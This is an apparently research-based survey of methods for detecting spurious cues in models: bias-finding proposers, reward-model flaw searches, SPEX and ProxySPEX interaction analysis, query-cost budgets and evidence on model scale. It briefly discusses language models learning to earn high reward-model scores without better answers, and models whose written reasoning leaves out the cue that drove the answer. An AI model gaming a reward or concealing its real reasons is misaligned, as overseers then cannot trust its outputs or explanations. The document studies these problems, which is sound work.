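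To measure the hit rate, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to its prompt. The procedure found 34 of the 40 biases (85%) that they instructed the model to keep out of its reasoning, and it identified the direction correctly every time. In all six misses, the proposer suggested the right concept, but the filter removed it because the model's reasoning cited it. This result is therefore weak evidence of how well the proposer would find an unusual cue. Results also varied between runs. In five runs of the loan task on one model, a gender effect appeared every time and an effect of English proficiency appeared four times.

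### Candidates written as code

People can disagree about which texts fit a description such as "formal language". In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes each candidate cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One candidate might return true if a sentence contains "never". The tester can then run every candidate on the whole training set with almost no compute and without querying the target model.

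Their main example is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The proposer read unlabelled examples and suggested patterns. The researchers kept the patterns that correlated with a particular answer after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and did so again on held-out data. Ten patterns remained, including "no" or "never" in the second sentence and many words shared between the two sentences.

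To measure reliance, the researchers had a language model remove each pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured the change in the target's output. The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on 9 of the 10 patterns, and that its successor RoBERTa relied on 6. In the training data, the odds of the answer "contradiction" were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither model relied on this pattern, so a tester who examined only the training data would have wrongly reported it as a cue the models used.

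On film reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 word patterns that it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because words that express an opinion are legitimate evidence of a review's sentiment. That explains why the words aren't spurious, but not why removing them had no effect. A more likely reason is that the edits had to preserve the meaning. If "dull" becomes "boring", the classifier can still use the new word as evidence of a negative review.

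The proposer did help with a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Ranking single words by their link to the labels produced only insults. The dataset's creators had labelled eight identity groups by hand, including religions. The proposer's patterns included terms for six of these groups but missed "male" and "female".

The search for patterns needs labelled training data, which the developers of most large commercial models don't publish. When several patterns occur in the same text, the edits remove them together, so the measured effect can overstate the influence of any one pattern.

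### Flaws in reward models

Reward models have become a popular target for these searches. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. If the reward model favours long answers, the language model learns to write them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that they still had known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found newer problems, including a preference for the style of particular models.

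In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give the proposer a set of answers with the target reward model's scores, and it suggests features that are more common among the high-scoring answers. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a flaw if the reward model prefers answers with it but a strong language model, acting as judge, prefers answers without it. The proposer then writes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

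The researchers ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major benchmark for reward models. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from 7 of them. On new test data, 10 of the 17 passed the tests for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest of the ten was a preference for three spaces between words. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the proposer suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score. The next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. Extra spacing came next and raised the score by 0.91, and the search went on from there to triple spaces. Few people would have thought to test triple spaces, but the search reached them only because of that typo. A proposer that kept only features that already raised the score would have dropped the idea at the start.

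Some preferences also depend on the topic. Formatting an answer as a list barely changed the reward across a broad mix of questions (0.02 points), but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for how-to guides. A test on the broad mix alone would have missed this preference.

Whether a feature counts as a flaw depends on the judge. One of the ten confirmed flaws is suggesting that a user see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which many people would consider reasonable advice. The researchers checked the candidates by hand before the final test, but this one still passed.

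*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. It uses 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model to propose six mechanisms that might let a language model earn high scores without giving better answers. It then uses such mechanisms to build training examples for correcting reward models.

### What the proposer does not think of

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't find a bias that the proposer never suggests. The proposer reads only 30 inputs per task. If a cue appears in 1 of 10,000 inputs, the chance that any of the 30 contains it is about 0.3%. The proposer may still suggest the cue from general knowledge, as it could with religion or gender, but not if the cue is specific to one dataset, such as a reference number that a single branch of a bank puts on its forms.

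Other cues are hard to put into words. Ravuru and Srivastava note that their code can't express a topic or a style. In images, a scanner's slight blur would be similarly hard to express.

Another risk is that the proposer, the rewriter and the judge may share a habit, since all three are language models, often trained on similar text to the target. The proposer may then not propose testing it, and the judge may not flag it. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies, which makes it less likely that one rewriter's habits explain a result but doesn't help with a cue that no one proposes. People can also suggest cues, and a radiologist or a loan officer may know of oddities in the data that a language model has not encountered.

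A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for patterns in a benchmark for reward models. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, their search produced 95 candidates, and none passed the statistical tests. They could not tell whether this part had no surface cues or only cues that their code could not express.

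## How many queries a test needs

A search that finds no effect is informative only if it would probably have found one had it existed. That probability depends largely on how many queries a black-box tester can run. Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved how little feature scores can guarantee, also worked out how many direct queries are enough to detect that a model responds to a feature.

### A guarantee for direct queries

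The guarantee assumes that the model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving its input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. When several features move, d is the largest of their changes.

Suppose a feature starts at 0 and the tester can raise it to at most δ. If the feature has no effect, the output stays at 0. If it has an effect worth detecting, the output reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. The tester picks n values at random between 0 and δ, queries the model on each, and reports an effect if any output is above 0. This rule never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

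1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Because the model can't be steeper than L, its output stays above 0 for a distance of at least ε/L on either side of the point where it reaches ε. The output is therefore above 0 over a stretch of length 2ε/L, and a random query lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The tester misses the effect only if all n queries land elsewhere.

For example, suppose L is 1, the feature moves by up to 5% of its range (δ = 0.05), and the smallest effect of interest is 1% of the output's range (ε = 0.01). Each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five queries detect it 92% of the time.

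If p features move independently, the stretch becomes a p-dimensional box, and the chance that one query lands in it falls to (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. With the same values of L, δ and ε, the cost grows quickly:

| Features moving | Chance that one query detects the effect | Queries for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 224 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | about 21,960 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | about 209 million |

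The row for ten features is Bilodeau and colleagues' own example, in which the features are ten pixels of a watermark. They say that more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 87.7% for 20,000.

A more serious problem is that the formula includes the whole box around the point where the output peaks, even if part of the box lies outside the range being tested. If the output rises only when all ten pixels are close to their maximum, the peak is in a corner and only half of the box's width fits inside the range in each direction. The chance per query is then 0.2¹⁰, and 90% sensitivity takes about 22.5 million queries. Doubling L has the same effect on the number of queries, and a black-box tester usually doesn't know L.

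Choosing queries more cleverly could reduce the number needed, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower limit that holds for any way of choosing them, even if each query returns the model's gradient as well as its output. In this example, reaching 90% sensitivity without false alarms takes at least about 920 queries for ten features and 944,000 for twenty.

These figures are for the worst case, where the effect could be anywhere in the range. Testing for a watermark that the tester already suspects takes far fewer queries.

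### Counting the interactions

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to text, because a word can't move by 5%. A tester can keep or mask each word, and the difficulty is the number of combinations. A document of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words, about 166 million triples and about 8 trillion sets of five. Testing every pair means querying the model on the original, on 1,000 copies with one word masked and on 499,500 copies with two words masked. At 1,000 queries a second, testing every pair takes a little over eight minutes, but testing every set of five would take about 260 years.

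Methods that average each feature's effect can miss interactions between features. Suppose a model approves a loan application only if it contains exactly one of two phrases (an exclusive-or). Across the four possible combinations, the approval rate is 50% whether or not the first phrase is present, and the same is true of the second. An unweighted linear surrogate would therefore score both phrases zero, even though together they determine the decision.

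The same happens with an exclusive-or of more features, where the output is 1 if an odd number of them are present. But the formulas in Kang and colleagues' paper imply that Shapley values are all zero when the number of features is even and 1/3 each when there are three. The values have to add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty inputs, which is 1 with three features.

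A simpler test would detect the exclusive-or, since removing either phrase from an application that contains both turns a rejection into an approval. But removing one feature at a time misses redundant clues, so a tester who doesn't know what kind of interaction to expect would have to try many combinations.

### Finding interactions without trying them all

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids most of that work by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It describes a model's outputs with a Fourier transform for features that are either present or absent. Each set of features has a coefficient. The transform adds the coefficient to the output if an even number of features in the set are present and subtracts it if an odd number are.

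Fourier coefficients distinguish the gated and additive X-ray models, which had the same Shapley values. The coefficients for the finding and the hospital tag are −0.3 and −0.1 in both models, but the coefficient for the pair is 0.1 in the gated model and 0 in the additive one.

With 1,000 words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, far too many to calculate. SPEX looks for the large ones as follows:

1. Draw eight random patterns of words. Combining the patterns in every possible way gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. Query the model on each.
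2. Apply the Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and adds up those that share a bin. If only a few dozen are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient.
3. Flip a chosen group of words in all 256 masks, so that hidden words reappear and visible ones disappear, and query the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words. Each flip therefore answers one yes-or-no question about which words are in the set.
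4. Repeat with other groups until the answers identify the set.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far from their bins, which can expose others, and continue until no more appear.

The method repeats this procedure for three independent draws of patterns, because two large coefficients that share a bin in one draw will probably be in different bins in another.

The groups in steps 3 and 4 come from an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message after noise has corrupted parts of it. Here the message is the list of words in the set, and the noise comes from the smaller coefficients in the same bin. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the basic decoder always identifies the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong answers is at most five. This allows three wrong answers for a pair of words, but none for a set of five. A refinement that considers how clear each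 answer was can correct some further errors.

The number of queries is roughly C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂(n), where C is the number of draws (3), b the number of patterns (8), t the decoder's limit (5) and n the number of words. For 1,000 words this gives about 38,300. The actual number is 43,008, because the code comes only in certain lengths. The shortest code that covers 1,000 words needs 55 flips. Adding the unflipped round makes 56 rounds of 768 queries each.

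That is far fewer queries than testing all 8 trillion sets of five would take. The number also grows slowly, by about 3,840 queries each time the document doubles in length.

### How well SPEX predicts the outputs

To measure faithfulness, Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 new random masks for each input and calculated how much of the variation in the model's outputs the surrogate predicted. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the surrogate did no better than always guessing the average output.

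| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions about several articles, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

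SPEX does better in every row, but its lead is much smaller for the long inputs it was built for. The models were also small, DistilBERT for the reviews and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for the questions. Each random mask hides about half the input, so a high score doesn't show that the surrogate would predict the model's response to a nearly intact document.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can also fail if many interactions matter. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, its surrogates averaged 82 terms. Each term contains at most about five words, so well over half of the words in a review appear in none of them. This makes the explanation readable, but the omitted words could easily include a cue with a weak effect.

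The method can still find useful leads. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the modified one.

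A small version of Llama 3.2 was right only 11.8% of the time on the same question. SPEX identified the last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may strain an unstretched muscle. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence should make "don't pull" an easier answer. This increase is better evidence than the interaction itself, because the researchers made the edit and measured the result.

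### A cheaper search with decision trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold for the same faithfulness. They noticed that when a group of features has a large interaction, some of its smaller subsets tend to have one too. If "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" interact as a group, some of the pairs among them usually also have large coefficients. In 20 examples from film reviews and image captioning, more than 80% of the sets obtained by removing one feature from a large interaction were also among the largest interactions.

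ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees on the results. Gradient boosting fits small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it easily finds an interaction if one of the interacting features has an effect alone. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without further queries and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks that Butler and colleagues checked.

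The experiments used inputs of 60 to 512 features and between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks, where n is the number of features. For 64 sentences that is 768 to 3,072 queries, compared with 27,648 for SPEX. For 1,000 words the same formula gives about 20,000 to 80,000 queries, which is no clear improvement on SPEX's 43,008. The tenfold reduction in queries may still hold at that length, but these experiments don't show it. The reduction in running time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.

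ProxySPEX's trees did worse in simulations where the important interactions had no smaller ones inside them. In a pure exclusive-or, for example, no single split improves the prediction, so nothing favors splitting on either feature first. ProxySPEX therefore saves queries partly by giving up the ability to find interactions that feature-by-feature averages also miss.

### What sampled text adds to the cost

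The SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments on language models used numbers calculated from the models' internal scores or token probabilities. A tester with strictly black-box access gets only text, which can vary from run to run, so comparing one answer before an edit with one after it is not enough to show that the edit had an effect.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing groups of answers:

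1. Replace a token with one of its nearest neighbours, meaning tokens that an embedding model places close to it.
2. Sample several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding.
4. Compare the answers across the two groups with the answers within each group. If the token doesn't matter, answers from different groups should be about as similar as answers from the same group.
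5. Average the results over the neighbours, and repeat for the next token.

If a prompt has 200 tokens and the tester tries three neighbours for each, there are 601 prompts including the original. With 20 answers to each, explaining this one prompt takes 12,020 queries, and the method doesn't test for interactions between tokens.

Too few samples make the results unstable. When Rauba and colleagues compared the token rankings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation fluctuated at small sample sizes and settled as they added samples. Across seven models, these correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The researchers interpret the low correlations as a sign that the models are sensitive to different words, but noisy rankings would also produce low correlations. In their medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, though a heat map of that prompt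 would still have shown some words as darker than others.

Restricting the answers to "approve" or "reject" makes it easier to calculate how many queries a test needs. Suppose a model approves an application about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 385 runs of each version. A 5-point change requires about 1,560 runs of each, and a 1-point change about 39,000. The watermark example above, where the change to detect was 1%, rests on the assumption that a single query returns the exact output.

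Many testers avoid repeated runs by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. The model then picks the most likely token at each step, which hides most changes in probability. If an edit raises the chance of approval from 51% to 99%, the answer stays the same, but a drop from 51% to 49% reverses it. Tests at temperature zero also can't be used to measure how the model behaves for users who run it at a higher temperature.

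Sampling noise is a particular problem for SPEX when an effect depends on several words together. Suppose a model approves an application only if five particular words are all present. The Fourier transform spreads this effect over 32 coefficients of size 1/32, or about 0.031. If each of the 256 outputs in a round is a single yes-or-no answer, the noise in a bin can have a standard deviation of 0.5/√256, which is also 0.031. About one in six of the answers about which words belong to a set would then be wrong, or roughly nine out of 55. The basic decoder can't correct that many errors. Running each mask twenty times reduces the noise to 0.007, which makes wrong answers very rare in this case. Using twenty times as many masks would reduce the noise by about as much, with the same number of queries.

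### Repeats over prompt formats

The effect of a cue can also depend on unrelated details of the prompt. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues took prompts containing a few worked examples and varied formatting details such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation between fields. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats that meant the same thing. That was the most extreme case, and the model is now old, but it shows the risk of testing only one format.

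Suppose adding a school's name lowers the approval rate by 4 points when the application is a list of fields. A tester who has tried only that format doesn't know whether the name would have the same effect in an application written as a letter. To estimate the average effect across formats, the tester can divide the same number of runs among them, for instance by replacing 20 runs in one format with four runs in each of five. To find out whether the effect holds in every format, the tester needs the full number of runs in each, so testing five formats takes five times as many runs.

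The same reasoning applies to inputs. A tester who wants to estimate how much a cue matters on average usually learns more from a run on a new application than from another run on the same one. Repeats are necessary when the tester wants to explain a particular decision.

### A budget for 200 inputs

Suppose a lender wants to examine a language model's decisions on 200 loan applications. The costs below depend on these assumptions:

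- Each application has 1,000 words in 64 sentences. With the instructions, a query has 1,500 input tokens.
- The model replies "approve" or "reject" in five output tokens, without writing out any reasoning.
- The provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no discounts. A query then costs $0.00305.
- The lender sees only text and runs every version of an application 20 times.
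- Masking a word or sentence doesn't change the number of tokens.

| Test | Queries per application | Total queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected cue, with and without | 40 | 8,000 | $24 |
| The same in five prompt formats | 200 | 40,000 | $122 |
| Each word masked separately | 20,020 | 4 million | $12,200 |
| ProxySPEX on sentences (3,072 masks) | 61,440 | 12.3 million | $37,500 |
| SPEX on words (43,008 masks) | 860,160 | 172 million | $525,000 |
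| SPEX on words in five prompt formats | 4.3 million | 860 million | $2.6 million |
| Every pair of words | 10 million | 2 billion | $6.1 million |

For $24, the lender has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 percentage points in the average approval rate, assuming approvals are near 50% and the cue affects each application similarly. Explaining the same 200 decisions with SPEX costs more than 20,000 times as much and would take 40 days at 50 queries a second.

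With access to token probabilities, one run per mask would be enough, which would reduce the cost of SPEX to about $26,000 and that of ProxySPEX to about $1,900. A reasoning model that wrote 1,000 tokens before each answer would make every figure in the table about four times as high.

Masking whole sentences takes fewer queries than masking words, but it doesn't show which word in a sentence matters. The lender could run ProxySPEX on the sentences first and then mask words only in the few that had an effect. This would miss a cue whose effect disappears when the rest of its sentence is masked too. Even the full search can't find a cue too rare to appear in any of the 200 applications.

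## What changes as models get larger

The lender in the last example would need the same number of queries whether its model had one billion parameters (the weights set by training) or a trillion. Warnings about size tend to conflate the claim that larger models rely more on spurious cues with the claim that they are harder to probe. Either could be true without the other. For example, a large model might ignore hospital tags entirely and still take many queries to test.

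### Memorising the exceptions

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from small image classifiers. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on two datasets, each with a known spurious cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the models had to tell blond hair from other hair, and the cue was gender because few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, they had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue was the background because most waterbirds appear against water.

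The researchers sorted the test images into four groups by correct answer and cue, and recorded the model's error rate on its worst group. A model that uses gender to recognise blond hair will do badly on blond men, even if its average error is low.

On CelebA, the narrowest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong. As network width increased, average error fell but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit its training data perfectly. No model that fit the data perfectly got below 42.4%.

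A large enough model can get every training example right by following a rule for most of them and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends to favour the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions. In their simulated data, an easily read cue agrees with the right answer in 90% of the 3,000 examples, so a model that follows the cue has to memorise the other 300. The feature with a real connection to the task is so noisy that even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of the examples wrong, which would mean memorising about 476.

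A small model can't memorise 300 exceptions to the cue. The researchers also gave the rare groups extra weight in training, so a small model would get a lower training error by using the real feature than by following the cue. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the cue agreed with the answer only half the time, following it would have left 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better than small ones even on the worst group.

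This doesn't show that larger foundation models rely more on spurious cues. Without the extra weight for rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also ties the earlier result to reweighted training. Reweighting requires someone to label the cue, which is rarely possible for text and images collected from across the web. Foundation models also have so much training data that they seldom fit it perfectly, so the argument about exceptions doesn't apply to them directly.

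The 2025 paper suggests why size alone may not help. For a class of regression models, it proves a trade-off between reliance on a cue and test loss, so relying on the cue can improve performance on data like the training data. A larger model could therefore become more accurate on average without relying on the cue any less.

### One cue and two cues in 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to descriptions. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and received no extra training for the test tasks. The study measured general accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and resistance to a single cue on CelebA.

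The test with two cues used UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images. Each image shows a car typical of the city or the country, pasted onto an urban or rural background beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. To resist both cues, the background and the second object, a model has to recognise a pickup truck as a country car even on a city street next to a traffic light.

The table gives the rank correlation of accuracy with model size and with amount of training data. A value of 1 would mean that the larger model, or the one trained on more data, is always more accurate. For CelebA and UrbanCars, accuracy is measured on the worst group.

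| | ImageNet | CelebA (one cue) | UrbanCars (two cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be better at ordinary recognition and, to a lesser extent, at resisting a single spurious cue. With two cues, the correlation with size nearly disappears, although that result depends partly on the prompts. In a repeat of the test with 80 differently worded prompts, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19, which is statistically significant for 194 models.

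Larger models are often trained on more or better data too, so the researchers also compared models that differ only in size. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 such comparisons, with an average gain of 2.6 points. It was less accurate on CelebA's worst group in 16 of the 26, with an average change of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it was more accurate in 12, less accurate in 13 and tied in one, with an average change of −4.2 points.

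The UrbanCars average combines opposite results from two groups of comparisons. In the nine between SigLIP models trained on Google's WebLI images, the larger model did worse by an average of 14.9 points, while in the other 17 it did better by an average of 1.5 points. Some comparisons also share models, since a family with four sizes supplies six of them. These results are better evidence that size has no dependable effect on resistance to two cues than that it reduces resistance.

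The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both agreed with the type of car, but only 0.16 when both disagreed with it. Larger models apparently make better use of the surroundings, which helps unless the surroundings are misleading. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

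How training data is selected also seems to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion images with text, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group, while models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two sets of models also differ in design. In their comparisons of models that differ only in training data, the models trained on curated data also did better.

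### Larger language models

Many current language models have far more than 3.6 billion parameters. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The researchers changed a feature of each document that shouldn't affect the answer, such as its style, sentence order, file format or date stamp, and checked that the meaning stayed the same. The robustness rate is the share of cases in which the answer was right both before and after the change, or wrong both times.

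Robustness mostly rose with size in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but from 32 to 72 billion it fell significantly for changes of style and sentence order and for documents paraphrased by a language model. The largest model's robustness rate was 78.5% for changes of style and 95.0% for changes to metadata such as dates. The researchers selected cases on which two smaller models failed, so these rates don't describe ordinary documents. The changes test sensitivity to irrelevant features in general, and nobody showed that any of those features correlated with the right answer in training.

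Training can affect robustness as much as size does. DeepSeek-V3 had robustness rates of 93.6% to 96.5% across the five types of change. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with the same number of parameters, had rates of 83.3% to 87.5%.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test of image understanding from questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that a spurious cue might explain. For each cue, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the cue if at least one of three commercial models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures that contained it. This left 124 cues, such as ski poles that lead a model to describe someone walking as skiing.

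They tested 15 models, including four pairs that allow a rough comparison of sizes. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Smaller and larger model | Accuracy with the cue (%) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 32 billion | 42.8 and 42.4 | 79.8 and 77.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 and 90 billion | 42.6 and 38.1 | 73.1 and 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 23.4 and 47.0 | 73.6 and 82.7 |
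| o4-mini and o3 | 51.5 and 50.0 | 82.0 and 85.5 |

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the models in the last two rows, and o4-mini and o3 belong to different generations. Only GPT-4o clearly beats its smaller counterpart when the cue is present. Its true advantage may be larger, because it was one of the three models whose failures were used to choose which cues to keep.

Further training made a bigger difference than size did. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the cues raised its accuracy on real photographs with other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which fits the idea that relying on cues helps a model get ordinary questions right.

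In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) took Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained them further on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples followed a planted pattern, such as a needless date in every correct answer. After testing 162 trained models, they concluded that larger ones may be more robust but called the evidence inconclusive.

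Spurious cues still affect much newer models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It answered that this was incorrect and gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such errors to how developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the examples in a collection happen to share a phrasing or format, the model produces the behaviour whenever it encounters that phrasing or format.

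One search tool combines features of prompts, keeps the combinations that produce the worst responses and repeats the process. It was tested on three models that Anthropic sells as its small, medium and large versions: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Of the 75 prompts at the end of each search, 52%, 39% and 9% respectively made the model contradict the user without good reason. The figures were 28%, 15% and 32% for writing needless computer code, and 12%, 91% and 39% for sticking to the task while ignoring something like a user's distress. The three models rank in a different order for each behaviour. Because the prompts came from a deliberate search for failures, the percentages don't show how often ordinary users would see these failures.

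A larger model can also do worse for reasons unrelated to cues. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models do worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems and traces this to overthinking.

Larger models rely less on some spurious cues but not on others, and the choice of training data often makes a larger difference than size. None of this supports a general rule that reliance on spurious cues grows with size.

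### What makes a large model harder to probe

The formulas for how many queries a test needs take into account how steeply the model's output can change and how many words it combines at once, but not how many parameters it has. A larger model could be worse on both counts, but it could also be smoother, so size alone doesn't show whether a test will need more queries.

Most of the failures in earlier sections also occur in small models. The network that classified a masked image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle was an ordinary image classifier. The gated X-ray model has an interaction that its Shapley values do not reveal, even though it has only four possible inputs.

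Several other things, including input length, tend to grow with model size, and the evidence for their effect on probing varies. The effect of longer inputs can be calculated. If a document grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, masking each word once takes 100 times as many queries, each 100 times as long, so the model has to process 10,000 times as much text. SPEX needs only about two-thirds more queries for the longer document, but the model still has to process roughly 170 times as much text. The increase would be the same for a small model that accepted the same document.

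The variety of inputs is harder to quantify. An X-ray classifier receives X-rays, while a language model may receive loan applications, poems and computer code, and a cue can affect the output for one kind of input but not another. The reward model that favoured lists mainly in answers to how-to questions is a measured example, but it doesn't show that such differences increase with model size.

Free-form output creates a similar problem. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, but a language model can refuse, contradict the user or write a program nobody asked for. Murray and colleagues had to search separately for five kinds of misplaced behaviour, using a different written standard for each, which a language model applied as judge. Checking 100 cues in ten tasks for five behaviours would take 5,000 tests, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from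 0.05 to 0.00001. The premise that larger models have more uses, and so more tasks to test, is an observation about how people deploy them.

Querying a larger model usually costs more because it takes more computation, but total parameter count is a poor guide to the cost. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) compared 12 reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, and Qwen3.5-27B, which uses all 27 billion. The price also depends on how much reasoning a model writes. The smallest model in that comparison, OLMo-3-7B-Think, wrote the most, with a median of 3,818 tokens. MiniMax-M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, wrote a median of 827.

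A more capable model may also recognize more concepts that can serve as cues, since a model can rely on a cue only if it can detect it. A simple image network can respond to a bright corner, while a language model can respond to a dialect, a professor's opinion or a sentence about someone's religion. This argument is plausible and fits the finding that larger vision-language models make better use of surroundings, but neither the argument nor the finding establishes how many cues models of different sizes use.

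Such a count would be difficult even for a single object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest up to 32 cues that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. It ranked photographs by how clearly each cue was visible and kept the cue that made the largest difference to recognition. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the chosen cue was most visible and 67.6% when it was least visible. Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates the typical effect, and photographs with and without a road also differ in other ways. The researchers warn against using the results to compare models.

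Arcuschin and colleagues found different cues in two sizes of one model. In their hiring task, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 favoured candidates with African American names by 3.3 points, and the 27-billion-parameter version favoured women by 5.0 points. They reported no other effects for the two models in that task, after excluding cues often cited in the models' reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether the number of cues grows with model size, but it suggests that a tester shouldn't assume a larger model uses the same cues as a smaller one from the same family.

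Training datasets have become too large for people to inspect. The largest one used to train the 194 vision-language models contains 12.8 billion images paired with text, and viewing each for one second would take a person about 400 years. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* calls it impractical to label possible cues in data on this scale.

Secrecy about training data is often the more immediate obstacle. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on associations between sentence structure and subject area. It can't confirm this explanation for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because outsiders don't know whether those models trained on the dataset that contains the associations. Tülu 3's developers released its training data, so Murray and colleagues could use software to trace some of the model's odd responses to patterns in the fine-tuning examples. More training data can also reduce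 reliance on spurious correlations, since the vision-language models trained on more data tended to resist cues better.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning seems to be an easy way for a tester to find a cue. Researchers test whether the reasoning is complete by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

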